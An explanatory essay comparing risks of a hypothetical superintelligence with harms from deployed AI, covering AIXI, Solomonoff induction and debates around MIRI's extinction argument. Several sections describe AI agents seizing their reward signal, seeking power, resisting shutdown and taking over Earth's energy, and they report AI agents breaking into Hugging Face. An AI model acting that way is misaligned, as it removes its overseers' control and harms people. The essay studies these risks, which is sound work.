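# Comparing the risks of superintelligence with unbounded compute and the risks of deployed AI systems

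## What is being compared

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve the most attention. Some think the greatest danger would come from future machines that are far more capable than people and run on enormous amounts of computing power. Others point to systems already in use, which have crashed cars, leaked personal data and treated job applicants unfairly. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because they use the same words for different things and rely on different kinds of evidence.

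A *deployed system* is an AI system in use by the public, companies or governments, such as a public chatbot or the software a bank uses to judge loan applications. An *existing system* is any AI system that somebody has built, whether it is deployed or still being tested. Systems can do harm before they are deployed. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were under test. They were pursuing what the newsletter Big Technology called a testing goal. Strictly, this harm came from existing systems but not deployed ones, so a count of "present harms" depends on whether it includes such cases.

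A *superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No existing system meets that definition, though Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The word has also become looser in American politics. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general, which might include existing systems such as spam filters. The podcaster Liron Shapira lists a White House order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" in the notes to *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*.

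### Two meanings of "unbounded compute"

"Compute" means the amount of calculation a machine can perform. Taken literally, "unbounded compute" means *unlimited compute*, which is more than any physical machine could perform and exists only in theory. Used loosely, the phrase means a very large but finite amount, limited by physics, energy and money. A superintelligence running on this finite amount is a *physically possible superintelligence*.

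In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described a machine that would play chess perfectly. The machine considers every legal move in the current position, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line must end because the rules declare a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backward from the endings to find the best move. Shannon also estimated how long this would take. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs of moves give 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He calculated that at one line per microsecond, the machine would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This was a cautious figure, since his own numbers give something nearer 10¹⁰⁶ years.

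The exhaustive search is an early example of *unbounded analysis*, which means working out what a program would do with unlimited compute. It defines perfect play, but it also shows that unlimited compute does not make a player all-powerful. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who would look at the pieces for a moment, after which one would resign or they would agree on a draw. If the starting position is a draw under best play, more calculation cannot win it against a perfect opponent.

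The analysis does not show how to build a machine that plays well in an afternoon. Shannon criticised Edgar Allan Poe for assuming that a machine which always wins is as easy to design as one which sometimes wins. Poe had written about a supposed chess automaton and concluded that, since it sometimes lost, a human must be operating it. A human was in fact hidden inside, but Poe's inference was bad because a machine can play chess without playing it perfectly.

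For a practical machine, Shannon proposed stopping the search early and estimating which side stood better. A crude estimate counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, subtracts Black's total from White's, and adjusts for weaknesses such as isolated pawns. The machine searches a few moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the machine. If White has three moves, and the scores after Black's best replies are +1, −7 and −6, White plays the move that leads to +1. The machine makes mistakes because the estimate is sometimes wrong and because something important may happen just after the point where the search stops.

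Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, descended from this second idea. IBM's *Deep Blue* credits the victory to "brute force computing power". Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), reported in *Deep Blue* that it searched an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. That speed is tiny compared with Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines. Even if each position counted as a whole line of play, it would reduce the waiting time only by a factor of about 100.

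So the builders had to be selective. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine every line to a depth of about twelve moves, six for each side, and it followed some forcing lines much further. It scored positions on more than 8,000 features. More compute and knowledge of chess both helped it improve after an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips, but Campbell and colleagues recalled spending most of the time between the matches on the scoring.

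Like Deep Blue, a physically possible superintelligence might beat every human while still taking shortcuts, making errors and running short of time. Conclusions about a machine that never runs short of time may not hold for it.

### What anyone can know about each case

The comparison covers three cases, in order of increasing compute: AI systems in use now, a physically possible superintelligence, and an ideal agent with unlimited compute.

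People can study the risks of deployed AI systems through records and trials. They can investigate a crash, audit a hiring program, or compare workers who use a tool with workers who do not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The database shows that the harms are real, but it is a poorer guide to how common they are, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many uses went well.

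Superintelligence does not yet exist, so people extrapolate from the progress and failures of existing systems and argue about how a much more capable system would behave. Much of the argument concerns *misalignment*, meaning an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, made a typical claim in an interview for TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He said that if humanity builds superintelligent AI with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". Someone could accept this conditional claim and still think the overall danger is small, because they expect no superintelligence soon or expect the methods to improve.

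The ideal agent with unlimited compute is a mathematical object. The best-known example is AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The evidence about such agents consists of proofs, which are more certain than any evidence available for the other two cases. But the proofs apply only to the agent as its author defined it, and applying a theorem to a machine that someone could build requires a separate argument. A mistake in the set-up may also go unnoticed for longer than a mistake in working code, because nobody can run the program.

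### Severity, probability and plausibility

*Severity* is how much harm a scenario does if it happens. Grey and Segerie's scale starts with harm to particular people or places, such as a biased lending decision or a power cut. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, but leaves humanity able to recover. The top level is *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These levels do not correspond exactly to the three cases. Grey and Segerie's examples of catastrophe include mass unemployment and the surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, neither of which obviously requires a superintelligence.

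Probability is how likely the scenario is. The standard way to combine it with severity is to calculate the *expected loss* by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adding up the results.

Suppose one technology is certain to kill 1,000 people, so its expected loss is 1,000 lives. A second technology has a 90% chance of killing nobody, a 9% chance of killing 100 people and a 1% chance of killing 100,000. Its expected loss is 0 + 9 + 1,000, or 1,009 lives, which is almost the same. But nearly all of that loss comes from the worst outcome, whose probability may be very hard to measure. If the true probability is 0.5%, the second technology's expected loss falls to 509 lives, about half that of the first. If it is 2%, the expected loss rises to 2,009 lives, about twice that of the first.

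*Plausibility* means how well supported a scenario is, including both its probability and how firmly that probability is grounded. A roulette wheel and a stranger's hunch may both give a figure of about 3%, but only the wheel's figure is based on a well-understood mechanism. Even the people responsible for a machine can disagree widely about its risk. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives the example of NASA's space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100.

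Estimates of extinction from AI have weaker support than that, and critics say they look more precise than they are. In a Los Angeles Times commentary, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calls them "prophecies" that depend on "critical untestable assumptions". In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (the title refers to the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe), two writers on environmental risk ask for careful study of how disaster could actually happen instead of precise-looking percentages.

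These complaints about the numbers are fair, but they do not show that the danger is small, since a badly grounded estimate can be too low as easily as too high. Price adds that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that decision-makers have to work with them. Much of the dispute is about how they should do so.

### How the dispute arose

The public argument took its present form in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development, citing a "profound risk" to humanity. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that experts had warned for years about risks that were "real and here now", and that people should recognise science fiction "dressed up as science".

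Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be among the world's priorities, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation also called it crucial to address the negative impacts that people around the world already felt, though opponents often treat the statement as a demand to overlook present harm.

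The editors of *Nature* replied within weeks, in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering narratives". In Price's view, this ignores the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people take it seriously. The editors also suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. He also thinks that here they attacked motives when they needed to make an argument about the risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* that August, Brauner and Chan (2023) wrote that taking the larger danger seriously was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

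The argument revived in 2026. According to an opinion writer for the Financial Express, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged incidents between July and September in which their AI had got into outside computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his current and former employers of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

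According to the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger considered the risk from present models low but feared a superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He was worried about a physically possible superintelligence, not one with unlimited compute.

The replies of 2026 resembled those of 2023. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that AI was already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made the situation worse. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed predictions of an AI apocalypse as "complete nonsense". Suspicion about motives also returned. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry imposed. Big Technology reasonably answered that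 warnings of extinction would make very poor marketing because they invite pauses and hearings just as the companies need fast growth, though neither argument settles how large the risk is.

Hubinger and Scher argue that superintelligence should take priority, because humanity could lose everything and nobody yet knows how to build one safely. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Marcus would give more weight to deployed systems, whose harms are certain and can be measured and remedied. Price, like Brauner and Chan, declines to choose, arguing that the two kinds of risk are connected and that sound regulation has to deal with both.

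## What an agent with unlimited compute would do

Hutter first proposed AIXI, his ideal agent, in 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) pointed out that unlimited compute is not enough to produce an intelligent machine. It makes perfect chess easy, because Shannon's exhaustive search already defines what to calculate, but it does not make driving a car easy, because it is hard even to specify the problem exactly. AIXI is Hutter's attempt to specify the problem of intelligence in general. It combines a method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions. No physical machine could run it, so it is an example of "unbounded compute" in the literal sense.

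### Predicting with every possible program

The agent predicts using *Solomonoff induction*, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Suppose the agent has seen the digits 0101010101 and wants to predict the next one. One program prints 0 and 1 in turn forever. Another alternates for ten digits and then prints only 1s. Both fit the data, but the first prints 0 next and the second prints 1.

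Solomonoff's answer was to keep every program that fits and to give shorter programs more weight. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus ℓ. The total weight of some data *x* is then:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*. Each program's weight is the probability of producing it by flipping a coin for every bit. That probability is 1 in 1,024 for a particular 10-bit program, and each extra bit halves it.

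If the alternating program is 10 bits long and the other program is 13, the alternating program has eight times the weight. If these are the only two programs considered, the method gives a probability of 8/9 that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1 instead, the alternating program is ruled out and the other program gets all the weight.

Hutter presents this as a compromise between two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million 1s is simple because a few words describe it, while a random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

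The method quickly learns to predict any sequence that a program generates. Its error at each step can be measured as the square of 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct next bit. Hutter shows that these errors, added up over an infinite future, total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 347. Each time the method gives the correct bit a probability below one half, it adds more than 0.25 to the total, so this can happen fewer than 1,400 times, however long the sequence runs.

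No computer can do the calculation exactly, because it would have to know which programs eventually print the data. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. An ordinary computer with endless time could only get closer to the answer. Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of MIRI, explains that running AIXI would take a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

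### Choosing actions

AIXI applies the same weights to an agent that acts. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*. The candidate programs, now labelled *q*, take the agent's actions as input and print percepts, so each one is a complete theory of how the world responds. At step *k*, AIXI chooses this action:

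$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would print percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₘ in response to actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, so it leaves out any program that contradicts what has already happened. The bracket is the total reward from the present step to the final step, *m*.

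AIXI evaluates the chain of "max" and "Σ" backward from the end, much as Shannon's chess machine does. At each Σ it takes a weighted average over the percepts that might come back, whereas Shannon's machine calculated each move against the opponent's most damaging reply. At each "max" AIXI picks the action with the best average from that point on. The "arg max" at the front selects the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, receives a percept and repeats the calculation. The version in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) also multiplies later rewards by a discount factor, so distant ones count for less.

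A toy case shows the formula at work. An agent faces two buttons. It has pressed the left one once and received a reward of 1. Only three programs are in play:

| Program | Length | Weight | Left button pays | Right button pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0 | 1 |

The agent rules out program C, the shortest, because it contradicts the first press. Program A has four times the weight of program B, so the agent gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%.

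If one press remains, the left button gives a certain reward of 1. The right button gives 3 if B is true, which has a probability of 20%, and nothing if A is true. That averages 0.6, so the agent presses left. If ten presses remain, pressing left every time earns 10. If the agent tries the right button first, there is a 20% chance that B is true, in which case it keeps pressing right and earns 30. There is an 80% chance that A is true, in which case it switches to the left button and earns 9. The average is 13.2, so the agent tries the right button. It experiments without being programmed to be curious, because it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by not pressing left.

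Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he proves only that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also concedes that no agent can have a guarantee as strong as the one for prediction. A mistake may permanently deprive an agent of future rewards, whereas a predictor still sees the rest of the sequence after an error.

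He also designed a finite version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* that run within time *t* per step. It does better than any other agent within the same limits, but its running time is proportional to *t* × 2ˡ. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, 2ˡ is roughly 10³⁰¹, far more than Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines of chess.

### Taking control of the reward

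In 2003 Hutter treated reward as the means of control. People would be part of the agent's environment and would dictate what was good and what was wrong by handing out rewards. But the formula contains only the number *r* and has no term for the people who chose it or what they meant by it. Yudkowsky used AIXI as a standard example of an agent that would seize control of its own reward signal.

Hutter himself later helped develop this worry. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced reward-maximiser would probably interfere with the process that delivers its reward, with catastrophic consequences. Their argument is about a physically possible superintelligence and does not assume unlimited compute. Cohen explained it in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input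 Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter wrote a short version that appeared in The Decoder, a technology news site.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. This assumes away the hard problem of measuring what people value, but a difficulty remains because two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees.

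The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera records by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis. From then on, the agent maximises the number the camera records.

The argument rests on six assumptions, most of them open to dispute:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human would. *Contestable.* Cohen's reason is that an agent given one new video game after another cannot do well unless it works out what earns points in each. But a trained model might understand this without making reward its aim.
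2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and runs a test when the information is worth the cost. *Contestable.* Cohen has himself designed an agent that breaks this assumption, though he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning, the training of agents through reward, to produce agents that satisfy it.
3. The agent does not start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis. *Contestable, and it depends on the task.* For a chess program, "I am rewarded when I win" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that somebody could interfere with. An agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs little extra to represent the second theory.
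4. Experiments are cheap. Cohen thinks this very likely for a brilliant agent with many possible actions. It would fail for an agent that can only move chess pieces.
5. It is possible for the agent to gain enough power to secure its reward. *Contestable.* Cohen accepts that this would be hard and that the agent "would really have to take over the world".
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in direct competition. *Contestable.* As Shannon's two perfect chess players illustrate, greater intelligence does not win a game whose rules allow no win.

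The second, third and fourth assumptions work together, as in the case of the two buttons. Cohen gives the example of an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. This agent has no reason to run a test. In Solomonoff's weights, odds of a billion to one correspond to a difference of about 30 bits in program length, roughly the space needed to store a four-letter word. But if the agent cares about millions of years of reward, a test may be worthwhile even at very long odds.

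The agent then causes a catastrophe by continuing to protect its reward, which it can always make slightly more secure. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people might all damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce those dangers a little. Cohen imagines an agent that is already almost certain of its reward and still acts to cut the remaining risk from one in a million to one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth and would be left with none to live on.

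One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and signalling to the agent that the number on it was not its real reward. Cohen replied that if people pressed a button whenever a reward did not count, the agent could adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. But he thought that adding many such complications might bias an agent against the camera hypothesis, and he wanted researchers to find out whether it would.

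Another host asked why the agent would not just alter its own code or memory, which seemed much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that setting a memory cell to its maximum achieves little if people switch the machine off the next day. That matters only to an agent that cares about future rewards. An agent that maximises only its next reward has no reason to prevent the shutdown, and such short-sighted agents are among the safer designs Cohen recommends.

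*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the danger with a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains, so that reward no longer depended on food or anything else useful. The paper also sets out design principles meant to remove an agent's incentive to tamper. For example, an agent that judged every plan by its present reward function would see no gain in replacing that function with a more generous one. This would not by itself stop the agent from covering the camera, because that changes only the function's input.

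### Why study a machine that nobody can build?

Defenders of unbounded analysis argue that it separates a lack of hardware from a lack of understanding. Shannon lacked only a machine fast enough to run his program for perfect chess. Poe, a century earlier, could not have stated such a program for a machine of any size, because he lacked the idea of searching through moves and replies. If nobody today can state a safe and useful program even for a computer with unlimited compute, then AI safety researchers, like Poe, lack understanding that better chips will not provide.

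*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) compares assuming unlimited data and compute to planning a road trip from New York to Los Angeles. The driver of a petrol car can ignore filling stations when choosing a route because there are plenty of them, while the driver of an electric car has to plan around charging points. Because compute and data are growing quickly, John Wentworth treats them like the filling stations and looks for the problems that remain when both are unlimited.

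With unlimited compute and data, Solomonoff induction or something like it gives the best possible predictions. Wentworth therefore asks what would still go wrong if a system predicted perfectly. In the magic box example, the agent's correct predictions about the camera lead it to cover the lens.

John Maxwell, a commenter on the post, objected that some failures may be specific to one algorithm. His example was the "malign universal prior", the conjecture that some of the short programs in Solomonoff's sum contain intelligent beings who would distort its predictions for their own purposes. We can learn little from such a failure about a system that never uses Solomonoff induction.

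Wentworth agreed that one algorithm's failure does not show that a problem is hard. A designer with unlimited compute can use Solomonoff induction but does not have to, and any design that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. If choosing another method avoids the failure, the problem is easy. A problem is a good candidate for being hard only when nobody knows any way around it, even with unlimited compute.

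By this standard, AIXI's failure is weak evidence because AIXI is only one design. Failed attempts to specify a safe alternative would be stronger evidence, but even they would not show that no safe system can exist. Developers train existing systems without being able to say exactly what the training produces, so a training method might yield a safe model by luck or for reasons nobody understands. Such a model would count as a solution, but nobody could be confident that it was safe.

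A designer can also limit how much compute a program uses, so extra compute need not make a safe design dangerous. But the design has to include that limit. A program that uses whatever compute it has may consider only the box hypothesis on a small machine, then find the camera hypothesis on a larger one. Its developers would have tested it on the small machine and seen nothing wrong.

### From AIXI to real systems

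AIXI considers every program that fits its experience, so it considers the camera hypothesis from the start. A physically possible superintelligence can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible theories and might never take that one seriously. A claim that is true of AIXI by definition therefore needs evidence when it is made about a real machine. Yudkowsky calls AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere" of the subject, meaning that it is unrealistic but people must understand it before they can understand more complicated cases. The comparison is a fair defence of the method, although physicists can check their idealised spheres against real ones.

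A more serious difference is that AIXI's goal is built into its formula, while other systems are trained. In many common training methods, reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust the model after it has acted, and the finished model need not represent that number. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an influential essay on the Alignment Forum, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. A system that learned to fetch pizza might pursue the pizza rather than the reward.

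Knowing about reward is also different from pursuing it. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it, because taking the drug would change what he cares about. Similarly, an advanced system could form and fully understand the camera hypothesis without acting on it.

Cohen replies that a system working on many unfamiliar tasks has to keep discovering what counts as success. If it does so by tracking reward and choosing actions that increase it, it will act like a reward-maximiser whatever its deeper motives. This is plausible for agents that plan ahead using an explicit prediction of reward. It is less convincing for a system that learned to value the tasks themselves, which might refuse a high score that came from cheating. A 2023 note by its author limits the essay to "model-free" methods, which adjust behaviour without building a model of the world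 to plan with, so the essay does not cover planners such as AIXI.

AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who cannot be harmed by anything inside the game. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite the rule by which it chooses actions, so it could not properly understand that it runs on a computer that someone might damage or reprogram. A real machine that knew where its hardware was would not have this blind spot. AIXI is therefore a poor guide to how a real machine would protect itself. This hardly makes a real reward-maximiser safer, since it would have reason to guard its hardware as well as a camera.

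Unlimited compute simplifies the theory when only one agent has it, but a related problem arises when the world contains more than one such agent. AIXI's candidate theories are all programs that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is outside that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the possibilities that the first one considers.

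Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair, an agent they call joint AIXI. It uses a single set of weights to predict both its own actions and the world's responses, as though one program produced them all. They proved that even in one of the simplest possible worlds, where each percept copies the agent's last action, joint AIXI never learns to predict the copying reliably for some sequences of actions. When they rescaled the weights so that the probabilities added up to 1, the agent could learn any world without randomness.

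Both results assume an opponent chooses the actions to cause trouble. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome sequence itself, or whether the positive result also holds in worlds with random events.

Wyeth and Hutter view an earlier MIRI design, reflective AIXI, more favourably. It relies on an imaginary device that can answer questions about machines that also consult it, so an agent can reason about others of its own kind. A computer could approximate its behaviour, getting better answers the longer it ran. But the design still assumes unlimited compute, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would handle recursive self-improvement. This is a large gap because Hubinger expects a dangerous superintelligence to arise through that process.

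Research on more realistic agents also finds that the danger depends on their design. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI system tends to cause catastrophe if it pursues a fixed consequentialist objective, which judges actions only by their outcomes. The paper adds that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in an unwanted way, have been harmless, and that developers can typically correct them by changing the objective. Its conclusion therefore applies most clearly where developers cannot or do not change the objective in time.

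The theory gives good reason not to build a highly capable agent that plans far ahead to maximise a reward signal it can reach, but it does not give the probability that anyone will build one. The weights in AIXI's formula are the probabilities the agent assigns to possible environments. An estimate of expected loss depends on which designs companies will choose, how capable those systems will become, and whether people will be able to correct them, which the weights do not measure.

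## The case for ranking superintelligence first

People who rank superintelligence first worry about a physically possible superintelligence, one with "unbounded compute" in the loose sense. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI's *The Problem* gives a shorter version. Both build on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide audience. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion while assuming much less about how intelligent the machines would be.

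The argument has five premises:

1. People can build superintelligent systems, and will probably do so.
2. The aims of these systems are likely to differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Most such aims would give a system reason to take resources and control away from people.
4. A capable enough system would succeed.
5. People could not reverse the loss.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. To reach 90% through five premises, a person must be about 98% sure of each one, given the ones before it. At 80% for each premise, the result is 33%, and at 50% it is 3%. Even 3% is three times the risk that NASA's engineers estimated for the space shuttle, so a person can seriously doubt every premise and still find the danger alarming.

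### Whether anyone can build such a system

MIRI accepts the first premise mainly because human intelligence is not an upper limit. The birth canal limits the size of the brain, while developers can enlarge a computer by connecting more chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to outplaying every human in three days.

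MIRI concludes from cases like this that once AI can do a task at all, it very soon does it far better than any human. Chess is a counterexample, because programs played passable chess for much of the forty-seven years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. A long period of roughly human-level AI would change the danger, because researchers could study how such systems fail and use them to help make their successors safe. MIRI rejects using them to make their successors safe, since that means relying on misaligned systems to solve misalignment. Still, the history of chess gives no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level.

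### Whether its aims would differ from ours

MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term result. Such a system does not need feelings or desires. For example, Stockfish, a leading chess program, always plays to win and finds another plan when an opponent blocks one. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long and difficult projects has to behave like this, because otherwise it would fail the first time something unexpected happened. AI companies are trying to build such systems because they would be useful.

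Developers train AI systems without knowing exactly what the training produces, so they face two problems. *Outer alignment* means choosing the right goal, and *inner alignment* means getting the system to adopt a chosen goal. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, yet people came to like sweet and fatty food for its own sake. This preference helped them survive and reproduce until junk food was invented. A trained system might likewise pursue something that was linked to success during training but no longer is afterwards.

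Some training methods may avoid the problem. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced reward-maximiser to be catastrophic, but they argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause extinction. They reply to six counterarguments, most of which involve part of the program hijacking the whole for its own ends.

If they are right, the premise holds for only some kinds of AI. But an AI that faithfully imitates people would not obviously become much more capable than people, so companies that want superhuman results have a reason to train with rewards as well.

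### Instrumental convergence and its critics

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Suppose a system's only aim is to move a ball up a hill, which its designers didn't intend but which seems harmless. The system cannot move the ball if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal, and extra energy and equipment would help. People who interfere are obstacles, just as a wall would be. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without hating it.

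Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three separate claims in it:

- *Goal Realization*: certain means, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
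- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad uses money to illustrate the difference. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, very few people try to rule the world. In his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom inferred Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, but an argument for extinction needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

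#### The argument from misalignment

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is commonly defended on the grounds that developers will deploy misaligned systems, and that such systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that whether they would seek this much power depends on how misaligned they are. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed everything.

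He does not think the usual examples show errors on that scale. In one, researchers rewarded a simple program for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, a program learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

Language models understand people's instructions much better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he admits is far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

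Defenders can reply that a conversation shows what a model knows about morality, while their premise is about what guides its actions. MIRI points out that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. In July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although they could presumably have explained why breaking into other people's computers is wrong. The agents were not trying to disempower humanity, so the incident does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

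The bank example is inconclusive because Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks, and MIRI claims that a trained system may not have such values.

#### The argument from counting goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence. In 2021 they proved that for most possible goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut itself down for good or enter a room with two states, A and B, and move freely between them. If the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned at random to shutdown, A and B, shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, the agent does best by staying on.

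Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state *s* as:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

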